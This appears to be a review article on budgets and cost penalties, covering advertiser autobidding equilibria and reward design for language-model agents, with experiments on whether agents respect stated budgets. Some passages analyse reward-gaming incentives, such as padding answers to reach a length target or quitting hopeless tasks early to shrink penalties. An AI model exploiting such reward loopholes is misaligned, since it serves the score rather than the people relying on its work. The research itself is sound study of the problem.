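Feng and colleagues prove a limit on how much efficiency is lost when advertisers set budgets strategically, even though the bidding programs aren't given the advertisers' full preferences. If the advertisers don't randomize, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the maximum liquid welfare. If they randomize, or don't know each other's preferences, the guarantee falls to a quarter. Some markets have no equilibrium without randomization.

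These guarantees still hold if advertisers can set only budgets. If they can set only maximum bids or return targets, which have the same effect in this model, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of advertisers. A maximum bid doesn't limit the total bill, so an advertiser who fears a very large bill may bid too little. A budget removes that risk. It can therefore make the whole market work better, even though it leads a program to spend its whole allowance.

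An advertiser who cares about surplus may still have reasons to choose a target. Aggarwal and colleagues describe one that arises when one department of a company sets the goals and another runs the campaigns. The department that sets the goals may find it safer to give the other a simple goal and a clear limit.

Another explanation is that the platform might change the rules after seeing the bids, for example by raising its reserve prices. Aggarwal and colleagues report a theorem by Andres Perlroth and Aranyak Mehta that a surplus-maximizing advertiser facing such a platform prefers a program with a target to one that takes an ordinary bid. With ordinary bids, advertisers would protect themselves by bidding far below their true values, so the platform would earn less if it removed the target option.

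### Simulations and data from real auctions

The theorems about equilibrium don't show that bidding programs will reach one. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) studies the learning process instead. It proves that if every advertiser uses the paper's algorithm, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible, whether or not the bids settle. In simulations the bids sometimes didn't settle, but the algorithm still met every budget and return requirement and achieved high liquid welfare compared with the alternatives.

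Another simulation, by Aggarwal and colleagues, compared types of auction using artificial advertising data. Value maximizers produced more welfare and more profit for the platform in first-price auctions than in two auctions that extend second-price rules to several ad positions. When the programs could use different multipliers for different groups of ads, welfare and profit fell in the first-price auctions. This fits the example in which A used a cheap ad to pay for an overpriced one. The size of the effect could be quite different in a real market, since the researchers generated the values themselves.

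Aggarwal and colleagues cite a study of real online advertising auctions by Negin Golrezaei and colleagues, which found that some buyers behave as if they had to meet a minimum return. This supports the use of ratio floors in the models, but the study doesn't test how much value the floors waste.

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues used real-world data to examine whether advertisers would gain by misreporting their values and budgets to a first-price pacing system. They found very little incentive to do so, according to *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026). The examples with two advertisers may therefore exaggerate the problem for markets with many, where each has only a small effect on prices. To test the revenue and efficiency results directly, researchers would need to compare similar markets in which bidders had different objectives.

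## Training language-model agents with budgets and cost penalties

Objectives are easier to compare in language-model agents than in live auctions, because researchers can train copies of one model on the same tasks and change only the reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

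Many of these tasks have a yes-or-no result, so the basic reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table matches six kinds of reward to the forms of objective in earlier sections.

| Reward | Corresponding objective |
|---|---|
| Task success alone | Best result, with no limit on cost |
| Success only within budget | Best result within a budget cap |
| Fixed penalty for overspending | Budget cap, with a fine for breaking it |
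| Penalty that grows with the overrun | Value alone up to the budget, value minus a charge beyond it |
| Charge on every unit | Value minus cost, if the price per unit stays the same |
| Learned price | Value minus a charge that the training program adjusts to enforce a limit |

As with any budget cap, an agent rewarded only for succeeding within budget can stop once it has completed the task, but it has no reason to spend less than the budget allows.

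### Limits that hold only on average

Researchers often treat training under a limit as a constrained decision process. The agent makes a series of choices that each have a cost, and it must maximize expected reward while keeping expected total cost below the limit. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. The training program raises the penalty when average cost is above the limit and lowers it when it is below, much as a pacing controller adjusts its estimate of a budget's shadow price.

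A limit on the average lets an agent exceed the budget on some tasks if it stays under budget on others. Suppose half the tasks have a budget of 10 steps and half have a budget of 30. An agent that takes 18 steps on every task stays below the average budget of 20 but exceeds every 10-step budget.

Limiting how often the agent overspends has the same weakness if the limit covers all budgets together. With six equally common budgets and an overall limit of 5 percent, the agent could exceed the tightest budget in 30 percent of runs and never exceed the other five. This may be its best policy, because extra steps often help most where the budget is tightest.

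Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) address this in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* by giving each budget its own penalty for overspending and its own limit, which is that the agent should exceed the budget in no more than 5 percent of runs. For the larger of their two models, each update changes the penalty by 0.06 times the difference between the actual rate of overspending and the limit. If the agent exceeds one budget in 55 percent of runs, the penalty for that budget rises by 0.03 at the next update, without affecting the others. The agent can still overspend on some tasks, such as hard ones, and compensate by staying within budget on others that have the same budget.

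An agent can also save tokens in one part of a task and use them in another. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes a reward for a language-model tutor with separate allowances of 150 tokens per turn for visible text and 512 for hidden reasoning. With a combined allowance, the tutor could skip the reasoning and use those tokens for a longer lecture. The reward also gives long turns more weight than short ones, because the tutor could otherwise reduce the penalty for a long lecture by adding short filler turns.

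### An experiment with eleven rewards

Lamb and colleagues, who work at Apple and the University of Oxford, compared eleven rewards using two sizes of the Qwen3.5 language model, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. They trained the agents in two simulated environments:

- **AppWorld:** the agent carries out everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. The budget limits its steps, its API calls (requests to an app) or its tokens.
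- **BabyAI:** the agent moves through a grid, opens doors and picks up objects. The budget limits its turns, but it can make several moves in one turn.

Each agent learned to manage one resource in one environment, with six budgets. To choose the AppWorld budgets, the researchers first trained an agent on task success alone and recorded how much it spent. They then picked budgets between the 1st and 90th percentiles of that spending. For the 9B model, the step budgets ranged from 10 to 29.

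Within each setting, all eleven rewards used the same starting model, prompts and budgets. The prompt stated the total budget and included advice on saving the resource. The agent saw its remaining budget after every turn. The training program collected eight attempts at each task with the same budget and subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two attempts score 1 and six score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successes count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25. If all eight score the same, the agent learns nothing from the group.

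In the formulas below, R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and c is spending divided by the budget. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and Λ is the learned penalty rate for spending. The last three columns show the scores for a budget of 20 steps.

| Reward | Formula | Success in 10 steps | Success in 30 steps | Failure in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success alone | R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
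| Truncation | R, but the run stops at the budget | 1 | not possible | not possible |
| Success within budget | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed negative reward | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear overrun penalty | R, minus ½ × min(c − 1, 1) if c > 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Exponential overrun penalty | R, times e^(−2(c − 1)) if c > 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Sigmoid overrun penalty | R, minus 2σ(2(c − 1)) − 1 if c > 1 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
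| Sigmoid penalty from the start | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.73 |
| Charge on every unit | R − min(c/2, 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Learned price | R, minus Λ if c > 1 | 1 | 1 − Λ | −Λ |
| Combined penalty | R, minus Λ + ½ × min(c − 1, 1) if c > 1 | 1 | 0.75 − Λ | −0.25 − Λ |

The learned price is capped at 1 when it is the only penalty and at 0.5 in the combined penalty, so a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget. The caps may keep the price too low to bring overspending down to 5 percent.

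### Which rewards produced success within budget

Lamb and colleagues measured how often each agent completed the task without exceeding its budget. For each budget, they calculated how far each reward fell short of the best one, and averaged these gaps over eight combinations of model, environment and resource. They call the average gap "regret". The table covers the ten rewards that depend on the budget.

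| Reward | Regret, in percentage points | Share of budgets where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Combined penalty | 2.92 | 10.8% |
| Success within budget | 3.33 | 12.4% |
| Charge on every unit | 3.75 | 11.6% |
| Sigmoid overrun penalty | 3.82 | 20.1% |
| Sigmoid penalty from the start | 4.31 | 14.0% |
| Exponential overrun penalty | 4.32 | 7.8% |
| Fixed negative reward | 6.00 | 16.1% |
| Learned price | 7.46 | 3.1% |
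| Truncation | 7.56 | 6.6% |
| Linear overrun penalty | 14.01 | 3.1% |

The top few rewards are too close to rank with confidence, since most results come from a single training run. When the researchers repeated one AppWorld experiment with different random seeds, success under the linear overrun penalty varied by about ten points at intermediate budgets, while success under the sigmoid penalty varied by a few points. The sigmoid penalty still generally did better at tight and intermediate budgets, so the evidence that the linear penalty performs poorly is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the top rewards.

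The linear formula may have done badly because its penalty never exceeds 0.5. A success that takes five times the budget still scores 0.5, well above any failure. This rewards an agent for finishing the task even far over budget, but the researchers counted only successes within budget.

Truncation and success within budget give the same reward for anything an agent does before its budget runs out. Truncation then stops the run, while success within budget lets it continue but gives it zero reward. If another attempt in the group succeeded within budget, the overspending attempt scores below average, and training discourages all its actions, including those after the budget ran out. Lamb and colleagues think this extra information explains why success within budget has lower regret, although training with truncation takes less compute because it skips the extra steps.

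With the fixed negative reward, the agent generally had the highest compliance, finishing within budget most often when nothing forced it to stop, but it completed fewer tasks successfully. The researchers did not publish a full compliance ranking. Suppose an agent must either give up, which scores 0, or take one last action, which will complete the task within budget with probability p and otherwise take the run over budget. Under the fixed negative reward, the last action has an expected score of p − (1 − p), so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds one half. Under the success-within-budget reward, it is worthwhile whenever p is above zero.

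The combined penalty probably did better than the learned penalty alone because it penalizes large overruns more than small ones. Early in training, all eight attempts at a task with a tight budget may fail and overspend. The learned penalty subtracts the same amount from each, so every attempt matches the group average and the agent learns nothing. With a budget of 10 steps, the linear part of the combined penalty still gives a 12-step attempt a better score than an 18-step one. However, agents can learn to keep overruns small without such a penalty. The reward for success within budget and the fixed negative reward don't depend on the size of an overrun, yet both generally led to fairly small ones.

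No reward produced perfect compliance in every setting, so Lamb and colleagues advise principals with a strict budget to keep a hard cutoff as well. The gains from training carried over to unfamiliar work. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks and on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, the AppWorld agents with step budgets did better than both the untrained models and the agents trained on success alone.

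### How spending changed with the budget

The agents trained on task success alone spent more on harder tasks, but their spending hardly responded to the stated budget. They could see the same budget messages as the other agents, but their reward didn't depend on the budget.

Agents trained with budget-based rewards generally used more steps and tokens when the prompt stated a larger budget, most clearly on hard tasks. Three of the better agents also made more API calls per step when the budget was smaller, about 1.9 with 10 steps compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget, although its prompt also recommended combining calls.

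The number of API calls rose sharply with the difficulty of the task but changed little with the budget. One possible reason is that an agent can take fewer steps by putting several calls into one block of code, but it still makes the same number of calls. If a task needs 15 calls, an agent with a budget of 30 has little use for the other 15.

An agent that seeks the best result within a cap can be expected to spend more when the cap is higher. The extra spending isn't necessarily wasteful, since the agents that spent more generally also completed more tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra successes were worth their cost, because nobody put a value on a completed task.

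These agents also had stable costs, since a step always counted as one step. Agents that buy data or other services may face changing prices and quality. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, adopt success within budget as the agent's goal but argue against training on it under these conditions. A tool that was reliable during training may become unreliable later, so the agent would need frequent retraining, and every practice run with a paid tool costs money.

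Their alternative leaves the agent as it is and adds a program that simulates the rest of the agent's plan before each purchase. To allow for repeated attempts, the program divides each tool's price by the estimated chance that the tool will give a useful result, so a $2 tool that works half the time counts as $4. If the projected total exceeds the remaining budget, the program blocks the purchase and shows the agent the simulated plan. A setting can make this test stricter or more lenient. The experiment by Lamb and colleagues doesn't test this objection, because their agents never faced changing prices.

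### When a larger allowance lowers the price

Lamb and colleagues penalize spending, as the surplus objective (value minus cost) does, but they first divide it by the budget, so a larger budget makes the penalty for each step smaller. Under the surplus objective, a larger allowance shouldn't change spending unless the old one was too small. Their formula is R − min(c/2, 1), where c is spending divided by the budget B, so each step subtracts 1/(2B). With a budget of 10, that is 0.05, and a step is worth taking only if it raises the chance of success by at least 5 percentage points. Raising the budget to 29 lowers the penalty to about 0.017, so a gain of 1.7 points is enough. Once spending reaches twice the budget, further steps add no penalty.

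The same thing can happen in the running example, V(s) = 20√s. Suppose the agent pays a charge of 200/B for each dollar it spends, where B is its allowance in dollars, so the charge is $1 when the allowance is $200. The agent stops spending when its marginal return, 10/√s, falls to the charge.

| Allowance, B | Charge per dollar spent | Spending | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2.00 | $25 | $75 |
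| $200 | $1.00 | $100 | $100 |
| $400 | $0.50 | $400 | $0 |

Each time the allowance doubles, spending quadruples. An agent with a fixed charge of $1 would spend $100 in all three cases. The principal pays a dollar for every dollar spent, whatever the formula charges the agent, so the larger allowance eliminates the surplus.

None of the eleven rewards applied a fixed penalty per unit spent, so the results don't show how an agent trained to maximize surplus would respond to a larger allowance.

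A fixed cost penalty has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't respond to the budget. *Green SARC* (2026) compares a hard budget limit with a fixed-weight cost penalty for controlling agents' spending on a set of jobs. Some weights allowed only cheap jobs, so little work was completed, while others allowed every job and exceeded the budget every time. No weight in between kept spending close to the budget. The weight determines which jobs are worth their cost, so when many jobs offer a similar return, a small change in the weight can accept or reject nearly all of them.

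### Length rewards for single answers

Earlier research on budgets mostly trained models to write one answer, usually to a mathematics problem, without using tools. In *L1* (2025), Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck put a token target in the prompt and used two rewards:

- **Exact length:** a correct answer earns 1, minus a charge for every token above or below the target. A wrong answer earns 0 minus the same charge.
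- **Maximum length:** a correct answer earns 0.5 at the target, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer, within a range of 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns nothing.

The table shows scores for correct answers with a target of 2,000 tokens and a charge of 0.0003 per token.

| Length of a correct answer | Exact length | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.80 |
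| 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The exact-length reward encourages the model to use its full token allowance. A model that solves the problem in 500 tokens can raise its score from 0.55 to 1 by adding 1,500 tokens of padding. The target length is a set point, like the target returns Google introduced for advertisers. This reward suits a user who wants an essay of a certain length better than one who just wants a correct answer. The maximum-length reward encourages the model to finish early. Its penalty per token is the same for every target, unlike the per-step penalty that falls as the budget grows.

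DAPO, a training system for mathematical reasoning, penalizes only very long answers. As Lamb and colleagues describe it, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The penalty is zero up to a threshold, then rises linearly to 1 at the maximum length. If the maximum is 20,000 tokens and the penalty starts at 16,000, an answer with 18,000 tokens loses half a point. Answers with 500 and 15,000 tokens lose nothing, so the penalty doesn't encourage brevity over most of the range.

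The linear overrun penalty in the eleven-reward experiment is adapted from DAPO's rule. It starts at the budget and reaches its maximum at twice the budget, whereas DAPO's penalty starts before the maximum length. The adapted penalty therefore gives an agent no warning as it approaches its budget, so its poor result doesn't show that DAPO's rule works badly.

In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette reduce the reward for a correct answer according to how long it is compared with other correct answers to the same question. A 2,000-token answer loses a lot of reward if the model usually needs 500 tokens for that question, but little if it usually needs 8,000. This avoids penalizing the model for hard questions. It also means that the penalty per token isn't fixed, so a model that was wordy on every question would not lose more reward than a concise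 one. Training still makes answers shorter because shorter correct attempts at a question always score higher than longer ones.

Wrong answers receive no reward under this rule, whatever their length. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a similar choice for its search and general tool-use agents, whose training penalized tool calls only in correct runs. Its training for knowledge work penalized them in all runs. When the penalty also applies to failed runs, an agent that is unlikely to succeed can improve its score by giving up early. The agent has no reason to stop on a hopeless task if only correct runs are penalized, and the same is true of a reward that shrinks by a fixed factor at each step.

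### Effort settings in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek

Commercial models often let users choose an effort level instead of a budget. To build Kimi K3, released in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained separate expert models for different effort levels. Lamb and colleagues report that the reward for these experts changed abruptly at a limit, and they based their own fixed negative reward on that design. Research notes by Diogenes / Oratis, titled *Kimi K3*, describe nine experts, each for one combination of subject area and effort level. Moonshot then trained a single model to imitate all nine. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced that the model would use maximum effort by default at launch, with low and high settings to follow.

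DeepSeek, another Chinese company, used a price per token instead of a limit. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose prompt states an effort level, b, from 1 to 100. During training, each answer's reward falls by

k(b) × ℓ/L

where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is a fixed reference length. The charge k(b) falls exponentially as the effort level rises, and a cap limits the total deduction. If p(ℓ) is the chance of solving the problem after ℓ tokens, the model maximizes p(ℓ) − k(b)ℓ/L and should stop where

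p′(ℓ) = k(b)/L

This is the surplus rule, with a solved problem worth 1 and a penalty of k(b)/L for each token. The penalty per token falls as the user requests more effort, whereas the per-unit charge in the eleven-reward experiment depends on an allowance.

The exponential schedule makes the effort setting easier to use. Suppose the benefit of another token halves with every 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and the penalty per token halves with every 10 points of effort. Each extra 10 points then adds 2,000 tokens to the best reasoning length, whatever the starting level. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* presents this relationship as an approximation, since effort instructions can also change how the model approaches a problem. The relationship also doesn't hold once the total penalty reaches its cap, because further tokens then don't increase the penalty.

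The measured results show diminishing returns. The table compares effort levels of 25 and 100.

| Test | Success at effort 25 | Success at effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software tasks) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

These gains took about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Effort levels between 60 and 80 achieved most of the improvement with less than half the tokens of the maximum setting. The final increase to 100 made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long, for only marginal gains. The value of extra effort varied greatly between tests. On MathArena Apex, which contains very hard mathematics problems, the average answer grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and success rose from 25.3 to 65.6 percent. On GPQA Diamond, which contains science questions, success rose by only 1.3 points.

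Higher effort always lengthened runs, but success sometimes levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings. The agents' results also depended on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. With the Claude Code scaffold, agents used comparatively few extra tokens on the software tasks and improved least.

DeepSeek used a different penalty for teams of agents, in which a lead agent can create helpers and assign them work. The reward includes a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for elapsed time, which is estimated from the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. Ten helpers that each work for ten minutes in parallel therefore add no more to the penalty than one helper does. The lead agent has a reason to finish quickly but no reason to save tokens on parallel work, and the bonus encourages it to use more helpers.

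In preliminary tests, the teams beat single agents at every time limit. On ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks, the best team met the test's standard in 30.0 percent of runs with an eight-hour limit, compared with 20.4 percent for the best single agent. Comparing them at equal time is useful to a principal in a hurry, but one who pays by the token would need a comparison at equal cost.

### Length biases in the training method

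The method that turns rewards into updates can also change how much an agent spends. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, scores each attempt against its group's average and divides the resulting update by the attempt's length. Suppose two failed answers each score 0.25 below their group's average, one with 500 tokens and the other with 5,000. Each token gets a push of −0.0005 in the short answer and −0.00005 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly, and over many updates failed answers can grow longer.

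The reward in this example depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on token use. Among correct answers, training favors shorter ones, because each token of a short success gets a stronger positive push than each token of a long one. Someone who saw only the long failures might therefore wrongly conclude that the objective rewarded spending.

Zichen Liu and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and proposed a version of the algorithm that doesn't divide by length. Lamb and colleagues used that version for all eleven rewards, so this bias doesn't explain the differences between them.

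The corrected version also drops GRPO's step of dividing each score by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With that step, a very small penalty per token can discourage long answers as strongly as a large one. If every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only because of the length penalty. Doubling the penalty then doubles both the differences and the standard deviation, so the updates stay the same.

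The order in which answers finish can also bias training. DeepSeek's system begins an update once it has enough finished answers, while others are still running. Short answers tend to finish first, so they dominate the early updates, and the model could learn to write answers that are too short. To reduce this bias, the engineers limited how many answers from each dataset could run at once and could discard some short answers that finished early.

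## How agents behave when they are told their budget

Most people who use an agent can't retrain it, so they can only put a budget or a price in its instructions and hope it spends accordingly. Lamb and colleagues trained agents on budget-based rewards, and those agents did adjust to a stated budget. Agents without such training respond much less reliably, and most experiments on them don't test the effect of the objective.

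### A budget meter that made no difference

The plainest negative result comes from Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. Ramp sells software that companies use to control their spending, so it benefits if agents can't control their own. It gave GPT-5.4 real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50,000 tokens per problem. The agent worked through mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Ramp tried three ways of getting the agent to take notice of its budget:

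- **A meter:** the prompt showed how many tokens the agent had used and how many remained, and warned that going over would fail the task.
- **Efficiency grading:** the instructions also told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens.
- **A request tool:** the agent could ask for a larger budget.

No agent mentioned the budget in over 14,000 messages from models of several families. Ramp found no measurable change in success, average spending or the number of turns. Efficiency grading made no visible difference either, and the agents never used the request tool in over 5,000 turns.

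Efficiency grading is the most relevant of the three because it changed the stated objective without changing the task or the limit. An agent that followed the new objective should have spent less, unless the penalty was tiny compared with the reward for success. But Ramp doesn't publish the grading formula or the spending figures for this test, so a modest saving could have gone unnoticed.

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested more carefully whether stating a budget helps. They gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model 136 short programs to repair, four times under each of five conditions. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

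| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget stated, no cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated, no cap | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap, nothing added to the prompt | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap and an irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap and a stated budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Among the capped agents, the repair rate was 4.4 points higher for those that knew their budget than for those with nothing added to the prompt. This doesn't show that knowing the budget helped, because the fourth condition, which added an irrelevant sentence about the task being part of a batch of automated evaluations, raised success by 7.2 points. A countdown of the remaining tokens also did no better than a neutral line in the same place.

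The second row is more informative about spending. The model had a stated budget of 1,532 tokens, but nothing enforced it, and the model used six times that amount on average. Most of those tokens came from the 22 percent of runs that continued to a hidden ceiling of 40,000. The model had to submit a complete program at every turn and had no obvious way to give up, so the testing software may have contributed as much to the overspending as the model did.

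### Where a stated budget did help

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, got a very different result with the same benchmark and scaffold as Ramp. They limited the number of tool calls instead of tokens and added a "Budget Tracker" to the prompt of Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

| Limit on tool calls | Solved without tracker | Calls used | Solved with tracker | Calls used |
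|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 55.4% | 45.7 |
| 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 70.0% | 55.1 |

With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised success by 18.6 points and hardly changed the number of calls. The agent averaged 46 calls, so it must often have been close to the limit. The tracker probably raised success by prompting the agent to finish its work before the cutoff.

Ramp's agents had the same reason to finish in time, but the meter didn't help them. The models were different, and models can count tool calls more easily than tokens. The tracker also gives advice on how to spend the budget. Its web-search version includes instructions to run three to five queries at once while at least 70 percent of the budget remains, and only one when between 10 and 30 percent remains. Each update also includes a reminder to make the best use of resources. The comparison therefore doesn't separate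 the effect of knowing the budget from the effect of the advice. It also lacks a placebo, though the gain of 18.6 points is much larger than the one Nabi and colleagues got from an irrelevant sentence.

Information about cost can also reduce spending. When Liu, Tian and colleagues added cost feedback to the prompt of GPT-4.1 mini, it passed more tasks and used 56 percent as many tokens, but it still exceeded its budget in 32.8 percent of tasks. Agents therefore do not always ignore their budgets, but none of these prompts made an agent reliable enough to do without a hard limit.

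### Does a larger allowance raise spending?

Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that giving web-search agents a larger allowance of tool calls did little by itself. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The agent had separate, equal allowances for searching and for opening web pages.

| Allowance for each tool | Searches used | Pages opened | Correct answers | Cost per question |
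|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |

With an allowance of 100, the agent used about 14 searches and opened one or two pages. A larger allowance couldn't help much because the agent left most of it unused. It usually stopped when it believed that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. Since nearly nine in ten of its answers were wrong, misjudgment explains the early stopping better than any reward for using less. But these agents didn't know the size of their allowance, so the table can't show how they would respond to a stated budget.

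To get the agent to use more of its allowance, the researchers built a system called BATS. It checks each proposed answer and then starts a new attempt with what is left, until one of the two allowances runs out. With 100 calls per tool, it made 87 searches, opened 14 pages and answered 24.6 percent of the questions correctly. The cost per question rose from about 10 cents to about $1.10. The standard agent cost 79 cents per correct answer and BATS about $4.50, but each additional correct answer cost more than $8. The spending rose because the software kept starting new attempts, whereas the model had spent far less when it used its own judgment about when to stop.

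In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) told agents their budget and the price of every action. A local search cost 18 units, reading a document cost 22, and a "deep research" tool cost 260. In one test, GPT-5.4 faced 115 questions that it could answer only with deep research, at a total cost of about 322 units each. It never used the tool with a budget of 202 units, used it once with 370, and used it three times with 644. In 64 to 79 percent of runs, it made no tool calls.

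The other test used 72 questions that the agents could answer with one cheap search and a quick read. The table shows average spending.

| Model | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more when the budget was larger, although the questions were the same and the cheap route was enough. Gemini's use of deep research rose from 1.4 to 19.4 percent of questions. A surplus maximizer that recognised an adequate answer would have spent the same amount at every budget.

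The agents didn't behave like value maximizers either. The budget grew more than fivefold, but spending grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, and no model used much more than half of the largest budget. Sonnet and Gemini also overspent the smallest budget on average, even though an overrun counts as a failure on the benchmark. A large number in the prompt seems to have increased spending without determining the amount. Wu and colleagues ran each question only once per budget, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but spending rose with the budget in all three models.

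### Deciding whether to approve more spending

Ramp's agents never asked for more tokens, so Ramp required each agent that reached its limit to either approve a larger budget or end its work. Agents approved the larger budget 97 percent of the time when approval was the default and 79 percent when the prompt presented the two options neutrally.

An approval rate this high is consistent with good judgment. The agent was told to solve the problem, faced no penalty for using extra tokens, and was certain to fail if it refused, so an agent that maximizes success should always approve. The effect of the wording is harder to defend, because the default didn't change the penalty for using extra tokens or the chance of success.

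Ramp then gave the decision to a separate model, the controller, which hadn't done the work. The controller saw the task, the tokens used, the changed files, and the tests and commands that the agent had run. If it approved, it scored 1 if the agent went on to succeed and 0 if the agent failed. If it refused, it scored one half either way. When p is the chance of success, approving has an expected score of p, so the controller should approve only if

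p > 1/2

Ramp tested six models on 100 stalled runs, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. The test has a surplus objective in which a success adds 1 and continuing subtracts one half.

| Information given to the controller | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| The state of the work | 49% to 67% |
| The state of the work, and an overall success rate of about half | 52% to 62% |
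| The state of the work, and the chance of success for this task | 100% |
| The state of the work, and good advice from a colleague | 64% to 100% |
| The state of the work, and bad advice from a colleague | 6% to 52% |

Guessing would be right half the time. With only 100 cases, the margin of error is about ten points, so only Claude Haiku 4.5 at 65 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 percent clearly beat guessing without extra information. All six models made every decision correctly once they had the probability for each task, so they could apply the surplus rule but couldn't supply the estimate it requires. *AllocBench* (2026) similarly reports that leading models can divide up an abstract budget but fail to apply the skill when deciding whether to spend upfront on building a reusable tool.

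Ramp's accuracy figures imply that each of the six controllers approved between 53 and 59 percent of the runs, so their main problem was telling good prospects from bad ones. The figures don't support Ramp's explanation that the controllers were too optimistic, or its statement that four of them approved in almost every case. Ramp also mentions checks with different payoffs but gives no results for them. Those results would help show whether the controllers responded correctly to their objective, because one that did should approve less often when the payoff for refusing is three quarters instead of one half.

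### Forecasting the remaining cost

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, studied these estimates directly. They tested five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, a document search, real software problems and a simulated warehouse. The method had two stages:

1. The agent carried out the task with no budget constraint, and the researchers recorded every turn and its cost.
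2. They replayed the record to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn they asked how much more the task would take. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

The forecasts were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. These feasibility forecasts dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at forecasting.

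Even these poor forecasts could save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model called the task impossible would save between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and would lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of a completed task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at $1 each and completes 60. Early stopping saves half the cost of the 40 failures, or $20, but loses three successes. The principal gains if a completed task is worth less than about $6.70. The estimated savings leave out the cost of asking the model for a forecast at every turn. Early stopping could save almost nothing in the document searches, where runs were short.

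The experiment measures forecasting skill and doesn't show how an objective affects spending. The models had no budget while they worked, and their forecasts had no effect on what they did. Even an accurate forecast may not change an agent's spending, since the small models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment often didn't act on their own estimates.

### Agents that run out before they deliver

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under a real limit that they had to plan around. Each agent received a job with millions of similar items, such as deciding whether a document was written by a person or by AI. It had ten hours and the equivalent of five million tokens, far too few to send every item to a language model. It therefore had to build something that used less of the budget, such as a program or a small trained model, to label the whole set. The agents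 could check their remaining budget at any time, and were told in their instructions that the run would end when it was gone.

Ten models attempted three jobs twice each. Of the 60 runs, 21 ended because the agent ran out of tokens, eight of those without delivering the required output. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script to label thousands of items through paid calls, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

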